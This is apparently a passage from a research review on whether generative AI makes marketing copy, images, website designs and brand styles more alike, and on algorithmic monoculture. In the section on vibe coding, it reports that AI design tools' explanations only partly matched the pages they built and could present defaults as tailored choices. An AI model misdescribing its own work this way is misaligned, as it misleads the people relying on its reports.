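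If the same thing happens in marketing, someone who checks for repeated phrases could conclude that copy is becoming more varied when firms are making the same few points. But AI may not be the only cause of the change among applicants. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which may also have affected what applicants chose to write about.

The evidence on commercial text is much thinner. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Amazon that writes search advertisements for an online shop. It replaced templates that inserted a search term into a stock sentence, so advertisements for very different products could be almost identical. The new system retrieves information about the products and uses a version of Claude to write about them. In one test, its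 advertisements attracted up to 9% more clicks per view.

Liu and colleagues measured the advertisements' clicks, cost and approval by reviewers, but not how varied they were. Product-specific copy probably added variety within the shop, compared with one sentence for a whole category, but that doesn't show whether it made the shop sound more like its competitors. Human reviewers accepted 97% of 150,000 generated advertisements, and their reasons for rejecting the others included that the copy was too specific or too creative. Rules like these could remove some of the unusual copy that a model produces.

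None of these studies measured how the variety of real commercial copy changed after firms adopted AI, so they can't show how much that copy has converged. The laboratory results are good evidence that shared suggestions can make ideas more alike, but their effect sizes shouldn't be applied directly to a market, because most participants had one short session, with no client to please and no competitor to avoid. A firm may go through many drafts and reject a slogan that resembles a rival's, or it may be in a hurry and publish the first acceptable answer.

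The effect on a whole market also depends on how many firms use AI. An experiment typically compares a group in which everyone can use AI with a group in which nobody can. In the British survey, 18% of firms used large language models. If those firms were spread evenly across the market, both firms in a random pair would use one about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18). If only such pairs become more alike, average similarity across the market would rise by about 3% as much as in an experiment. At 80% adoption, it would rise by 64% as much.

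A good field study would follow the same sellers' product listings, rental descriptions or crowdfunding pages, starting several years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It would compare sellers who adopted AI with similar sellers who didn't, and check whether the two groups' copy was already changing at different rates. It would also measure wording and ideas separately, since the admissions essays suggest that the two can move in opposite directions.

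## What image generators do to the variety of pictures

Researchers have better before-and-after evidence for pictures than for marketing copy. Artists post dated work on public websites, and many say when they have used an image generator, so researchers can follow the same people as they start using one. Two studies do this on an art website used mainly by hobbyists, and a third covers a marketplace where businesses buy stock images. Researchers have much less evidence on finished advertisements, logos and packaging.

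### Artists who started using AI

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of one of the largest art-sharing platforms. To find the artists who used AI, they searched titles and tags for terms such as "Midjourney" and "Stable Diffusion", the names of two image generators, and added everyone who had posted in the platform's AI art communities. They identified about 5,800 adopters and treated the date of each artist's first AI post as the date of adoption. They then compared how adopters' work changed after that date with how other artists' work changed over the same period.

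Adopters posted about 7 extra works in the month they started and 15 extra in the next. Their output later settled below that peak but above its old level, for an overall gain of about 25%. Viewers also liked the new work more. By the sixth month, they marked a work as a favourite in 3% of views, up from 2% before adoption.

To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee calculated how far each work was from everything posted earlier. For subject matter, they had an AI model write a short description of each picture and compared the embeddings of the descriptions. For visual style, they compared embeddings of the pictures. The table shows how adopters' work changed relative to other artists'.

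| Kind of novelty | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fell | Rose slightly in the first months |
| Visual style | Fell | Fell |

The rise in peak subject novelty was only marginally significant. Subject and style are also not fully separated, because picture embeddings mix the two.

Zhou and Lee suggest that visual novelty fell because artists follow formulas when they write prompts and share customised models that reliably reproduce a particular style. If so, some of the sameness came from artists copying each other's methods rather than from the generators' defaults. Artists whose subjects became more novel tended to earn more favourites. Some of those with the most unusual visual styles seemed to earn fewer when their styles became even more unusual, but both findings are only correlations.

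The main weakness is that artists chose when to adopt AI. A newly enthusiastic artist might both try AI and post more, although Zhou and Lee ran several checks that make this less likely to be the main explanation. They also relied on artists to disclose their use of AI. Any who didn't would have been counted in the comparison group, which would probably make the effects look smaller than they were.

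### Average, best and total novelty

Higher output can explain why the average work became less novel while the most novel work became more so. Suppose an illustrator posts ten pictures a month. On a novelty scale from 0 to 10, eight of them score 4 and two score 8, so the average is 4.8. With AI, the illustrator posts twenty pictures a month, of which seventeen score 4, two score 8 and one scores 9. The average falls to 4.65, but the best score rises from 8 to 9.

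Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested whether this was happening on the art platform. They followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and matched those who adopted AI with similar artists who didn't. They represented each work's subject as a point in space and drew the tightest boundary around each group's points, like a rubber band around pins on a board. They counted the works at its corners as new ideas. To keep familiar subjects from counting as new, they included descriptions of 21,384 fine-art paintings in both groups from the start.

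After Midjourney's first release in February 2022, adopters contributed on average 2.2% more of these boundary works than the other artists. To remove the effect of volume, the researchers randomly discarded about 48% of the adopters' pictures, so that both groups had the same number. The adopters then had 2.1% fewer boundary works. AI had therefore made each picture slightly less likely to break new ground, but the adopters posted enough extra pictures to more than make up for it. The researchers found no sign that AI improved artists' ideas in any other way.

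New ideas also came from a wider group of artists. Among adopters, the most prolific tenth of contributors supplied about 35% of the boundary works before AI and about 23% by the end of 2023, while the equivalent share among other artists stayed above 30%. Most of this change followed the October 2022 release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that users could customise.

The percentage differences are small, and the boundary is a crude measure of originality. A picture that cleverly combines two familiar subjects could fall well inside it. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately left out visual style, so their result doesn't show that higher output offset the decline in visual novelty. In the earlier study, even peak visual novelty fell.

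The effect on a firm depends on how it chooses its pictures. A firm that generates forty and publishes the boldest may benefit from the higher peak, but one that publishes the first acceptable picture will usually show its customers something close to the average.

### Stock images before and after AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace that sells stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. The marketplace began accepting AI images in December 2022, except in content featuring real brands or intended for news. The researchers could therefore compare about 1,450 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as "Starbucks", where the ban continued.

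The number of new images rose by 78% and sales rose by 39%, even though sellers who didn't use AI produced and sold less. The variety of images also rose, by 28% to 35% depending on the measure. This appears to contradict the fall in average novelty on the art platform.

But Goldberg and Lam measured variety as the distance between each new image and the average pre-AI image under the same search term. If sellers had uploaded a hundred nearly identical pictures of a tennis ball on the moon, this measure would have risen, because none of them would have looked like the older photographs. The result is good evidence that AI brought in pictures unlike the existing ones, but not that the AI pictures differed from each other. A new house style can add variety at first and then reduce it as the style becomes common. Knowing how similar the AI images were to each other would be especially useful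 in the smallest specialist markets, where they took over almost completely.

The marketplace also had safeguards that many firms lack. People and software rejected redundant submissions, and buyers preferred pictures that nobody had used before. A firm that generates its own pictures may have no easy way to check whether a competitor has published something similar.

### When models pass pictures to each other

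In these markets, people still decided which pictures to publish. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tested what happens when nobody intervenes. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a written prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and its description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this cycle 100 times. The researchers did 700 runs, combining 100 starting prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, with seven temperature settings for LLaVA, from 0.1 to 1.3.

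One run started with a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal. The pictures changed into people reading in a library, then into a grander library, and finally into a luxurious red room. Other runs drifted in a similar way, and the size of the changes from one step to the next levelled off after about 20 cycles. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups:

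- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- Gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- homes and food
- palaces
- villages and countryside
- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

The researchers call the results "visual elevator music" and compare them to stock photography. Higher temperature settings made each step less predictable, but the runs still ended with much the same motifs.

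The short descriptions probably explain part of the drift. Fifty words can't cover everything in a picture, so the generator fills the gaps with its defaults. If a description leaves out an unusual detail, the generator is unlikely to put it in the next picture, but it can easily add back a common one. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each cycle has a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

The exact number of motifs is uncertain. The researchers found roughly 15 to 20 groups when they grouped the results for each temperature separately, but only 12 when they combined all the temperatures. The combined set can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts, so the count must depend on the grouping method. Some groups, such as sports, are also so broad that two pictures in the same group might look very different.

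The drift itself is better supported, because it happened again when the researchers combined four image generators with four describing models and ran each pair from 40 starting prompts. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the image generator explained only 0.2%. A firm that automates its images might therefore do little to change the drift if it replaces the generator but keeps the same describing model.

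People also simplify what they pass on. In experiments since the 1930s, stories and drawings passed from one person to the next have drifted towards what people expected. Hintze and colleagues didn't run a human version of their loop, so their results don't show how much worse the models are than people. *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, a published reply, suggests that such drift could also erode the varied bodies of knowledge that creative work depends on, but that claim goes well beyond what the experiment measured.

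Automated advertising resembles the loop if one model makes the pictures, another describes or scores them, and the results guide the next round without human review. A human art director remembers the original brief, knows what competitors are running and can insist on keeping a strange detail. Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer of the advertising group WPP, told Nichols that work merges into a "beige middle-ground" only if agencies let the machine "both generate and judge" and can't explain what makes the brand different.

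The experiment discarded the original prompt after the first picture, but an automated advertising system can keep the product and the brief in every prompt. It can also learn from clicks. Both should help to stop an advert for running shoes from drifting to an unrelated subject, such as a lighthouse, although optimising for clicks could still pull different firms towards the same popular kind of picture.

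### Advertisements, logos and packaging

Nichols complains that brands of all sizes now use the same recognisable lettering from ChatGPT's image generator. Many readers will know what he means, but this is one person's impression and not a count. He would also miss AI-generated lettering that doesn't look AI-made.

Image generators have looks of their own. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports high accuracy in identifying which of four open models made a picture. Descriptions of one model's pictures tended to use words such as "warm", "dreamy" and "soft". The study didn't separate the possible causes of such a look or test commercial generators like ChatGPT's.

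Generators can also repeat symbols. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 kept using wedding rings and hearts to depict marriage, and open arms or released birds to depict freedom. Other models sometimes used different symbols, so a wedding venue might get a less predictable picture by switching models. But these are selected examples, with three pictures for each idea. Human illustrators might well draw rings and hearts too.

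A large experiment on complete advertisements found that working with AI made the advertisements' wording more alike. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They could choose one of seven stock pictures or generate a new one with DALL-E 3.

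In Ju and Aral's study, teams with an AI partner wrote advertising copy that was closer to the typical copy in their group, with an average distance 0.094 below the baseline of 0.303. Ju and Aral did not measure the variety of the pictures, but raters scored picture quality 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale when one partner was an AI. All the teams had access to DALL-E, so measuring picture variety would have shown the effect of an AI partner, not of image generation.

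Advertisers have some reason to avoid a generator's house style. *AI Disguise* analyses display advertisements that more than 7,000 advertisers ran, with over 16 billion appearances in total. AI-generated images attracted more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they didn't look like AI. Advertisers may therefore avoid the most obvious signs of AI, such as the lettering Nichols noticed. That wouldn't necessarily make brands more distinctive, since a picture can pass as an ordinary photograph and still look like a competitor's.

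Most research on logos has not tested whether different brands' logos look alike. *DOGS* (2026), which proposes a way to improve prompts for logos, measures the variety among logos made from one brief. This is useful to a designer who wants options, but a system could offer every client the same ten varied logos and still score well. To study brand distinctiveness, researchers would have to compare logos made for different clients. There seems to be no comparable measurement for packaging or product photographs.

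### Why brands are different from artists

A brand's pictures should resemble each other and differ from its competitors' pictures. The average similarity between pictures may not show whether they do. For example, two coffee roasters might have fifty pictures each. If pictures from the same roaster have a similarity of 0.8 and pictures from different roasters 0.4, the average over all pairs is about 0.6. The average is also 0.6 if both figures are 0.6, but customers could tell the roasters apart by their pictures only in the first case.

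The art-platform studies don't separate these two kinds of similarity. Zhou and Lee compared each work with a huge collection of earlier works, only a tiny part of which was by the same artist. The fall in average novelty therefore suggests that adopters moved closer to what was already common on the platform, and didn't merely settle into personal styles. But it doesn't show whether any particular artist became easier to confuse with a close rival, which is what a brand would want to know.

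Favourites are an imperfect guide to a brand's success too, because a viewer can favourite a picture after a single look. *One Tool, One Taste?* cites research in which people liked typical designs more at first, but liked unusual designs more after seeing them repeatedly. Brands often pay to show people the same look many times, so a style that gets fewer favourites on an art website could still be a good choice for a brand.

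Artists on the platform could also draw anything they liked. A coffee roaster usually has to show coffee, so it can make only limited use of the wider range of subjects that came with higher output. It depends more on visual style to set its pictures apart, and visual style on the art platform became less novel, both on average and at its peak.

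## Websites and interfaces built from a prompt

A brand's website combines layout, colours, wording and pictures, so it is a good place to look for a house style. Many people now make one by vibe coding, which means describing a website or program in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. A vibe coder receives a finished page and mainly decides what to change, whereas a copywriter who asks an assistant for ideas still has to write the advertisement. Lovable, which sells one of the best-known tools, reported about eight million users by early 2026 and around 200,000 projects built or updated a day, according to *One Tool, One Taste?*.

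### From request to launch

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, divided web vibe coding into stages numbered 0 to 5. They read 13 academic papers and 50 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, and tried six tools. Suppose the owner of a small coffee roastery goes through these stages.

At stage 0, the owner picks a tool, perhaps a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a specialised service such as Lovable. This choice can already affect the look, because a service may add its own templates, components and colour themes to what the model tends to produce.

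At stage 1, the owner types a request such as "a warm, welcoming website for a coffee roastery", which leaves nearly every design choice open. Of the six tools Shin and colleagues tried, only Replit prompted for more detail when a request was very short.

Even a detailed request leaves many design choices open. Rusia and colleagues illustrate this with a screen on which a clinic's administrator assigns roles to staff. The request fixed the navigation, colours, type sizes and components, but they could still list 51 page structures that would work. They also had a language model judge how conventional each choice was. Two designers choosing independently according to those judgements would pick the same structure only about 3% of the time. That figure rests on an assumption about how designers choose, not on observations of them. But the coffee roaster's request leaves far more open than the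 clinic's did.

At stage 2, the model writes the code and decides whatever the owner left out. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked a design tool from Google Labs five times to design the home screen of a meditation app. All five screens had a light background, sage-green colours and headings in the typeface Newsreader. Five requests for a meal-planning screen gave the same shade of green four times, and the same heading typeface and corner rounding every time. These are two chosen examples, but *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) also reports that pages written by language models tend towards one look and structure.

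AI-generated pages also have default wording. Shadeed lists signs that someone accepted an AI model's first attempt at a page, and one of them is text about what the product doesn't have. In his coffee example, the line under the headline reads "No fluff. No old beans." The list also includes headlines with a colour gradient and a small label above the headline, often with a rocket emoji. Shadeed is one designer, and he doesn't say how common each sign is.

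A model's defaults can also override the few details a prompt gives. Shin and colleagues found that AI designs for a Japanese retail chain were minimalist, although Japanese web design often favours dense information. The models had even presented the minimalism as a Japanese preference. The researchers also imagine a café owner in São Paulo who doesn't specify a local style and so gets the muted colours and plain lettering of a fashionable Western coffee shop.

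At stage 3, the owner sees the page for the first time, often with an explanation of the design. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such explanations match the pages by giving 24 tasks to five tools and checking each concrete statement against the resulting interface. About 75% of what the explanations described appeared in the interfaces, counting partial matches as half. An explanation that mentions the client's customers can make a default sound like a choice made for them, but the study did not test whether users believe such explanations.

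At stage 4, the owner asks for changes, such as a bigger header or a friendlier typeface, until satisfied. The owner asks to change only what they notice, so any default that looks fine is likely to stay. At stage 5, the owner publishes the site.

Shin and colleagues consider stages 1 and 4 the most important because that is when a person can state a preference, and they recommend adding deliberate friction there. They also describe a risk for larger companies with their own visual rules. If a product manager builds a page with AI close to a deadline, the engineers may publish it unchanged because rewriting the code to follow the company's rules would take too long. The brand could then gradually lose its own look, page by page. This is a plausible explanation of how defaults survive, but the researchers did not measure how similar the resulting websites were.

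It is less clear whether another tool would have given the roaster a different page. Imteyaz and colleagues also compared the five tools' interfaces for each task. The average distance in overall look ranged from 0.119, between Claude and a tool called v0, to 0.151, between ChatGPT and Google's Firebase Studio. Layout distances also fell in a narrow range, from 0.181 to 0.211, while colour distances varied more. The researchers conclude that the tools converge in look and layout.

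However, a narrow range shows only that all pairs of tools were about equally similar, which could also be true of five tools that made very different pages. The researchers did not compare the pages with human designs, and they banned outside code libraries, which may have made the pages more alike.

### Seventy-three real businesses

*One Tool, One Taste?*, by Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, looks at websites that graduate students made for actual clients in a course on business uses of generative AI. Each student built a promotional site for a different business, and the clients included taco trucks, wedding photographers, a fabric shop and an industrial contractor. The marking scheme rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics". Each student also had to show the site to someone from the business and to a possible customer, then improve it. The assignment strongly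 recommended Lovable but allowed other AI tools.

The researchers took screenshots of 73 homepages, turned each into an embedding and scored all 2,628 pairs by cosine similarity, multiplied by 100. The average pair scored 22.8, while the median site's closest match scored 49. Fourteen sites had a match above 70. The closest pair, at 86, was two IT consultancies whose pages both opened with a dark screen and had similar gradients and section order.

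Some of the gap between 22.8 and 49 would appear in any varied collection of websites, because a site's closest match is by definition the highest of 72 scores. The researchers haven't yet checked the scale against human judgement.

They also sorted the sites into groups, and one choice of settings put 64 of the 73 sites (88%) into six groups and left nine unassigned. The largest group had 21 sites, each with a large opening banner above a grid of matching cards. It included two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. The number of groups ranged from three to twelve across 60 choices of settings, though, so the six groups are a convenient way to describe the sites but don't establish how many styles exist.

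Knowing the kind of business removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which of the six groups a site fell into. Restaurant sites often had a large food photograph, but each of the large groups contained several kinds of business.

The Vendi score, which estimates variety without sorting anything into groups, was 12.0. Parts of the paper take this to mean that 73 design problems produced roughly a dozen designs. That reading is too strong. The researchers used the version of the score that corresponds to the inverse Simpson index, and it can be written as:

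Vendi score = 1 / (average squared similarity over all pairs, including each site with itself)

Suppose the 73 sites formed no groups and every pair had a similarity of 0.228. The average squared similarity would be (1/73) × 1 + (72/73) × 0.228², or about 0.065, and the score would be about 15. So most of the drop from 73 to 12 could come from slight resemblance among all the sites, even if no design were repeated. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim, reporting only visual concentration within this set of sites.

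The sites did share some details. Of the 72 sites whose typefaces the researchers could read, half had headings in one of two serif typefaces, Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond. Half used Inter for the main text. White, black, grey and cream covered 63% of the average page. Of the 54 sites with a vivid accent colour, 28 used a warm or earthy one and 11 used blue. These colours include those in photographs, so pictures of food on restaurant sites may explain some of the warm tones.

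The opening screens were more varied than the full pages. Their average similarity was 11.2 and their Vendi score was 24.2, although scores for different crops aren't strictly comparable. Students may have paid most attention to the part they saw first and left the sections further down to the tool. But the opening screens may vary more simply because they contain large photographs of different businesses.

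### What the study cannot attribute to AI

Besides the tool, the students had the same three-hour lesson, examples and marking scheme, and some apparently pasted text from the assignment into their prompts. They may also have seen each other's sites while they worked. Promotional sites for small businesses tend to have similar contents anyway, such as opening hours, a list of services and a contact button.

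The study has no outside comparison, so it cannot separate these influences from the tool's. The researchers plan to apply the same measurements to sites that professional designers made before generative AI and to sites made with template builders, which many small businesses would otherwise use.

For now, the results show that these AI-built sites resemble each other, but not that they do so more than human-made sites would.

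### What the builders noticed

Nine students recorded their screens and talked aloud as they worked, for a total of eight hours. Seven built their sites mainly by chatting with the tool. Boussioux and colleagues had an AI model label the recordings second by second, and people have not finished checking the labels, so the figures are preliminary.

The students' first prompts asked the tool to build something and often supplied content or constraints. Later prompts were narrower, and 56% of them asked for more of some quality, such as more professional or more modern. These words give the model little information specific to the business. Students also left some of their wishes out of their prompts. In the eight rounds of prompting with enough recorded speech to compare, they mentioned 38 intentions aloud but typed only 27. One student said that the site should not use AI-generated images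 but didn't include this in the prompt. The sample is tiny, and people may forget just as much when they brief a human designer, but a designer is more likely to ask about missing details.

The students made 440 spoken judgements of what the AI produced. The table shows what these judgements were about.

| Subject of the judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something worked | 185 | 42% |
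| How it looked | 154 | 35% |
| Whether it suited the business | 64 | 15% |
| Originality | 15 | 3.4% |
| Other | 22 | 5% |

Students rarely mentioned originality while they were building, even though they knew it counted towards their grade. In 14 of 54 rounds of prompting, they made no spoken judgement at all. They may have been silent in some of these rounds only because they were tired of talking aloud, since they spoke less as the sessions went on. There is no comparable record of people judging a human designer's work, so it isn't clear that AI makes people think less about originality.

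Students did care about originality. In essays they wrote afterwards, 48 of 78 discussed it or the generic look of AI designs. One student who built a site for a barbershop wrote that they had "intentionally avoided flashy colors and generic AI visuals". The essays were graded coursework, though, so students had a reason to mention the subject.

Builders with typical sites seemed about as pleased with them as builders with unusual ones. In a survey, 58 of the 73 builders rated their satisfaction with the AI at 6.4 out of 7 on average and the quality of their own site at 6.1. How much a site differed from the other 72 had a correlation of 0.00 with satisfaction, 0.13 with rated quality, and 0.06 with how strongly builders felt that they, and not the AI, had led the work. With this many people, the results rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

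A builder can feel they authored a design without knowing how typical it is, because that depends on everyone else's designs. Boussioux and colleagues call this "authored ignorance". Shadeed makes the same point about generated pages, which can look fresh until someone sees them among the others. The executives who kept inventing matcha snacks in EY's workshops were in a similar position.

The reasoning is sound, but the survey doesn't test it directly. It had no question about how original students thought their sites were, so it can't show that they overestimated their originality. People can also be satisfied with a site they know is ordinary. A better test would have each student guess how closely their site resembles the others in the class, before and after seeing them all. If the first guesses were inaccurate and the second were better, students probably misjudged the resemblance at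 first because they hadn't seen the other sites.

In the 65 essays that described feedback from the businesses in detail, the researchers found no request to make a site look less like other websites. Owners mostly asked for accurate information, and customers pointed out things that were hard to use. The owner of a coffee house, for example, wanted the opening hours and address at the top of the page because staff spent too much time giving them out by phone. The essays give students' summaries of the feedback, which may leave some remarks out. One student got feedback from AI characters who played the owner and customers.

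In a much larger test at Google Labs, Zhang, Bui and colleagues randomly assigned users of a live design tool to the usual version or to one that chose among more varied themes and pictures. Over 54 days, users asked for corrections in 37.9% of the labelled conversations with the usual version and 38.1% with the varied one. This also suggests that ordinary feedback is a poor guide to variety, since a company that tracked only correction requests would have had no reason to think that its usual designs were too similar or that the varied ones were better.

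### Fifteen models and 160 briefs

Rusia and colleagues include a comparison with human designers, which the student study lacks. Their Design Creativity Bench, from October 2026, has 80 design tasks, such as a patient dashboard or an account settings page. Each task has two briefs with the same goal but a different product, brand name and content, for a total of 160. Fifteen leading models designed a page for each brief, and human designers worked from the same briefs.

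To compare two pages, the researchers split each one into parts, such as a menu or a table, and matched the parts that were most alike. Large parts near the top of the page counted for more. They trained the measure to be sensitive to removed or rearranged elements, but not to changes in text or icons or to moderate changes in spacing. Layout and composition make up 90% of the final score and colour makes up 10%. Human reviewers also labelled 100 pairs of pages as distinct or repetitive. Given one distinct pair and one repetitive pair, the score ranked them correctly 85% of the time.

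The researchers score the difference between two pages from 0 to 1. A model's originality is the average difference between its page and the pages that other companies' models made for the same brief. Its range is the average difference between the two pages it made for the two versions of a task. The researchers also checked each page against a list of requirements drawn from its brief.

| Measure | Average of 15 models | GPT-6 Astra | Human designs |
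|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.646 | 0.764 |
| Range across briefs | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.902 |
| Requirements met | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.0% |

No model came close to the human designs on originality or range. The highest range score was 0.634, from GLM-5.3. But all fifteen models met more than 90% of the requirements, and several met slightly more than the human designers did.

The human figure for originality compares human pages with AI pages, so it doesn't measure how varied the human designs were. The range figure is also hard to interpret, because the two human pages for a task could come from two people, whereas the two AI pages always came from one model. The models also had no examples to work from, while designers could adapt examples from online galleries such as Behance, and different examples would lead to different pages.

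Designers do look at other people's work, so the comparison is realistic in that respect. But the designers had a gallery of examples and the models didn't, which may explain part of the gap. Giving the models the same examples, or taking them away from the designers, would show how much of the gap the gallery explains.

The researchers also tested only the models' default settings and didn't prompt for variety. That suits a study of what happens when users accept the defaults, but it doesn't show how varied the models' work could be. All the researchers work for Kombai, which develops AI tools for interface design and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose models produce repetitive designs. One of the galleries the designers could use was also Kombai's. The paper describes its methods in detail, but a repeat by researchers with no product to sell would be more convincing.

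The results also apply more to software than to brand websites. The briefs asked for pages such as tables, forms and settings, where people expect familiar layouts. Because the score gives little weight to colour and almost none to lettering, two brands with the same layout could score as very similar even if customers would never confuse them.

### How GPT-6 Astra can be both original and repetitive

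Of the fifteen models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality, meaning its designs differed most from other models' designs, and the lowest range, meaning they differed least from one another. It seems to have an unusual house style that it applies to most briefs.

Whether such a style helps a firm depends on what its rivals use. If a share p of them use the same model, the expected difference between the firm's page and a rival's is roughly:

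(1 − p) × originality + p × range

Rusia and colleagues use this formula for their diversity score. They set p at 10%, based on how often people used various models through one online service. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 0.637 for originality and 0.628 for range.

| Share of rivals with the same model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.646 | 0.637 |
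| 10% | 0.629 | 0.636 |
| 50% | 0.559 | 0.633 |

For a firm that wants to stand out, GPT-6 Astra has a tiny advantage when no rival uses it, but loses that advantage once about one rival in twenty does. When half of the firm's rivals use it, it is clearly the worse choice. The real disadvantage may be larger, because the range score compares pages for different products. Two coffee roasters would give the model much more similar briefs, so 0.472 probably understates how alike their pages would be.

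A high originality score can also come from poor work, because a page with missing controls or a muddled layout will differ from competent pages. Rusia and colleagues later tested eighteen more models, many of them small and cheap. One of these, Seed 1.6 Flash, scored 0.810 for originality, higher than the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the requirements. Originality scores are therefore most useful for comparing models that meet the brief about equally well.

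### Why checking a page against its brief misses sameness

One brief in the benchmark describes an application form for a mortgage lender called Hearthline. Its 18 requirements include the applicant's name, a purchase price of exactly $420,000 and a button that leads to the next step. If the page shows a loan amount, it must be $336,000, the price minus the deposit. An evaluator can check all of this using only the page and the brief.

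If every other mortgage lender copied the page and changed only the names and figures to suit its own brief, Hearthline's page would still meet the same requirements as before, and so would each copy. Its score would stay the same even though the page was no longer distinctive. Adding more requirements for the page itself wouldn't help, because distinctiveness depends on what the other pages look like.

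Expert ratings have the same limitation if the experts score each page separately. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional designers rate web pages for *AUV-BENCH* on eight qualities, including colour, typography, layout and how well the pictures fit the text. Two of the qualities concern consistency within a page, but none concerns how much a page differs from other pages.

A brief can ask for originality, as the students' assignment did, but someone still has to compare the page with others to see whether it is original. A teacher can do this by looking at all 73 sites. A business owner who sees only one page can check competitors' websites for close matches, but can't check the unpublished pages that the same tool is making for other businesses. The company that runs the tool is in a much better position to find those, because it can compare the designs it generates for all its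 customers.

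## When competing firms accept sameness and when they avoid it

A coffee roaster who notices that a competitor's website looks much like their own can pay for a different one or accept the resemblance. Accepting it may be the sensible choice for each firm, even when their combined earnings would be higher if one changed. Researchers have studied a related problem in hiring, where employers may share software that ranks applicants.

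### Two employers and one ranking

In a monoculture, many independent actors rely on the same system, so their choices become correlated. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. A tool that is better for each firm alone can leave all of them worse off when they all use it.

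In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a fixed value, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can make its own private ranking or use an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates independently, its first choice might still be available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under two conditions, there is always an algorithm, more accurate than the private rankings, that each firm will use whatever the other does, although their hires would be better in total if neither used it. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the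 first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm chose less accurately, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that fit the theorem, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 0.5, a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm, with a factor of 0.46, does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

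| The firm's own choice | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm chooses, so both adopt it and get 6.18 each. If both had kept their private rankings, each would have got 6.21.

The loss is only about half a percent, and in this example it occurs only if the algorithm picks the best candidate between roughly 59% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms wouldn't both adopt the algorithm, and above it, the greater accuracy would make up for the lost independence. Later work also suggests that the harm is usually limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that a shared technology can do only modest harm if firms can rationally decide whether to adopt it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026)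 sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

Firms can also use shared advice without all following it in the same way. If every employer interviews the top scorers from a shared algorithm, they all compete for the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that total welfare can improve drastically when employers respond strategically to the scores. A roaster could similarly reject a generator's first slogan because rivals have probably seen it too. But Parikh's one-word tests suggest that this may not help much, since models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the next one.

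### What carries over to style

Roasters who use a generator are like the employers in one respect. Each may get a better page than it had before, without having to consider how its choice affects the others.

But only one firm can hire a given person, so the second employer to choose gets a worse candidate. Any number of firms can use the same look, and they are harmed when customers confuse them or see no reason to prefer one. The value of a look therefore depends on who else has it, whereas a candidate's value is fixed. A generator also gives its users similar answers, not identical ones. For these reasons, the hiring theorem doesn't prove that a shared generator makes brands worse off.

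Other research looks at the applicants. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether systems built from shared parts tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would be rejected by all three. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 5.

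In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, which is a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Outcomes were consistently more alike when developers trained only a simple layer on top of the model than when they adjusted the model itself. The experiments used older models on classification tasks, so they offer little direct evidence about slogans or websites. But they suggest that how a firm adapts a shared generator may matter as much as whether it shares one.

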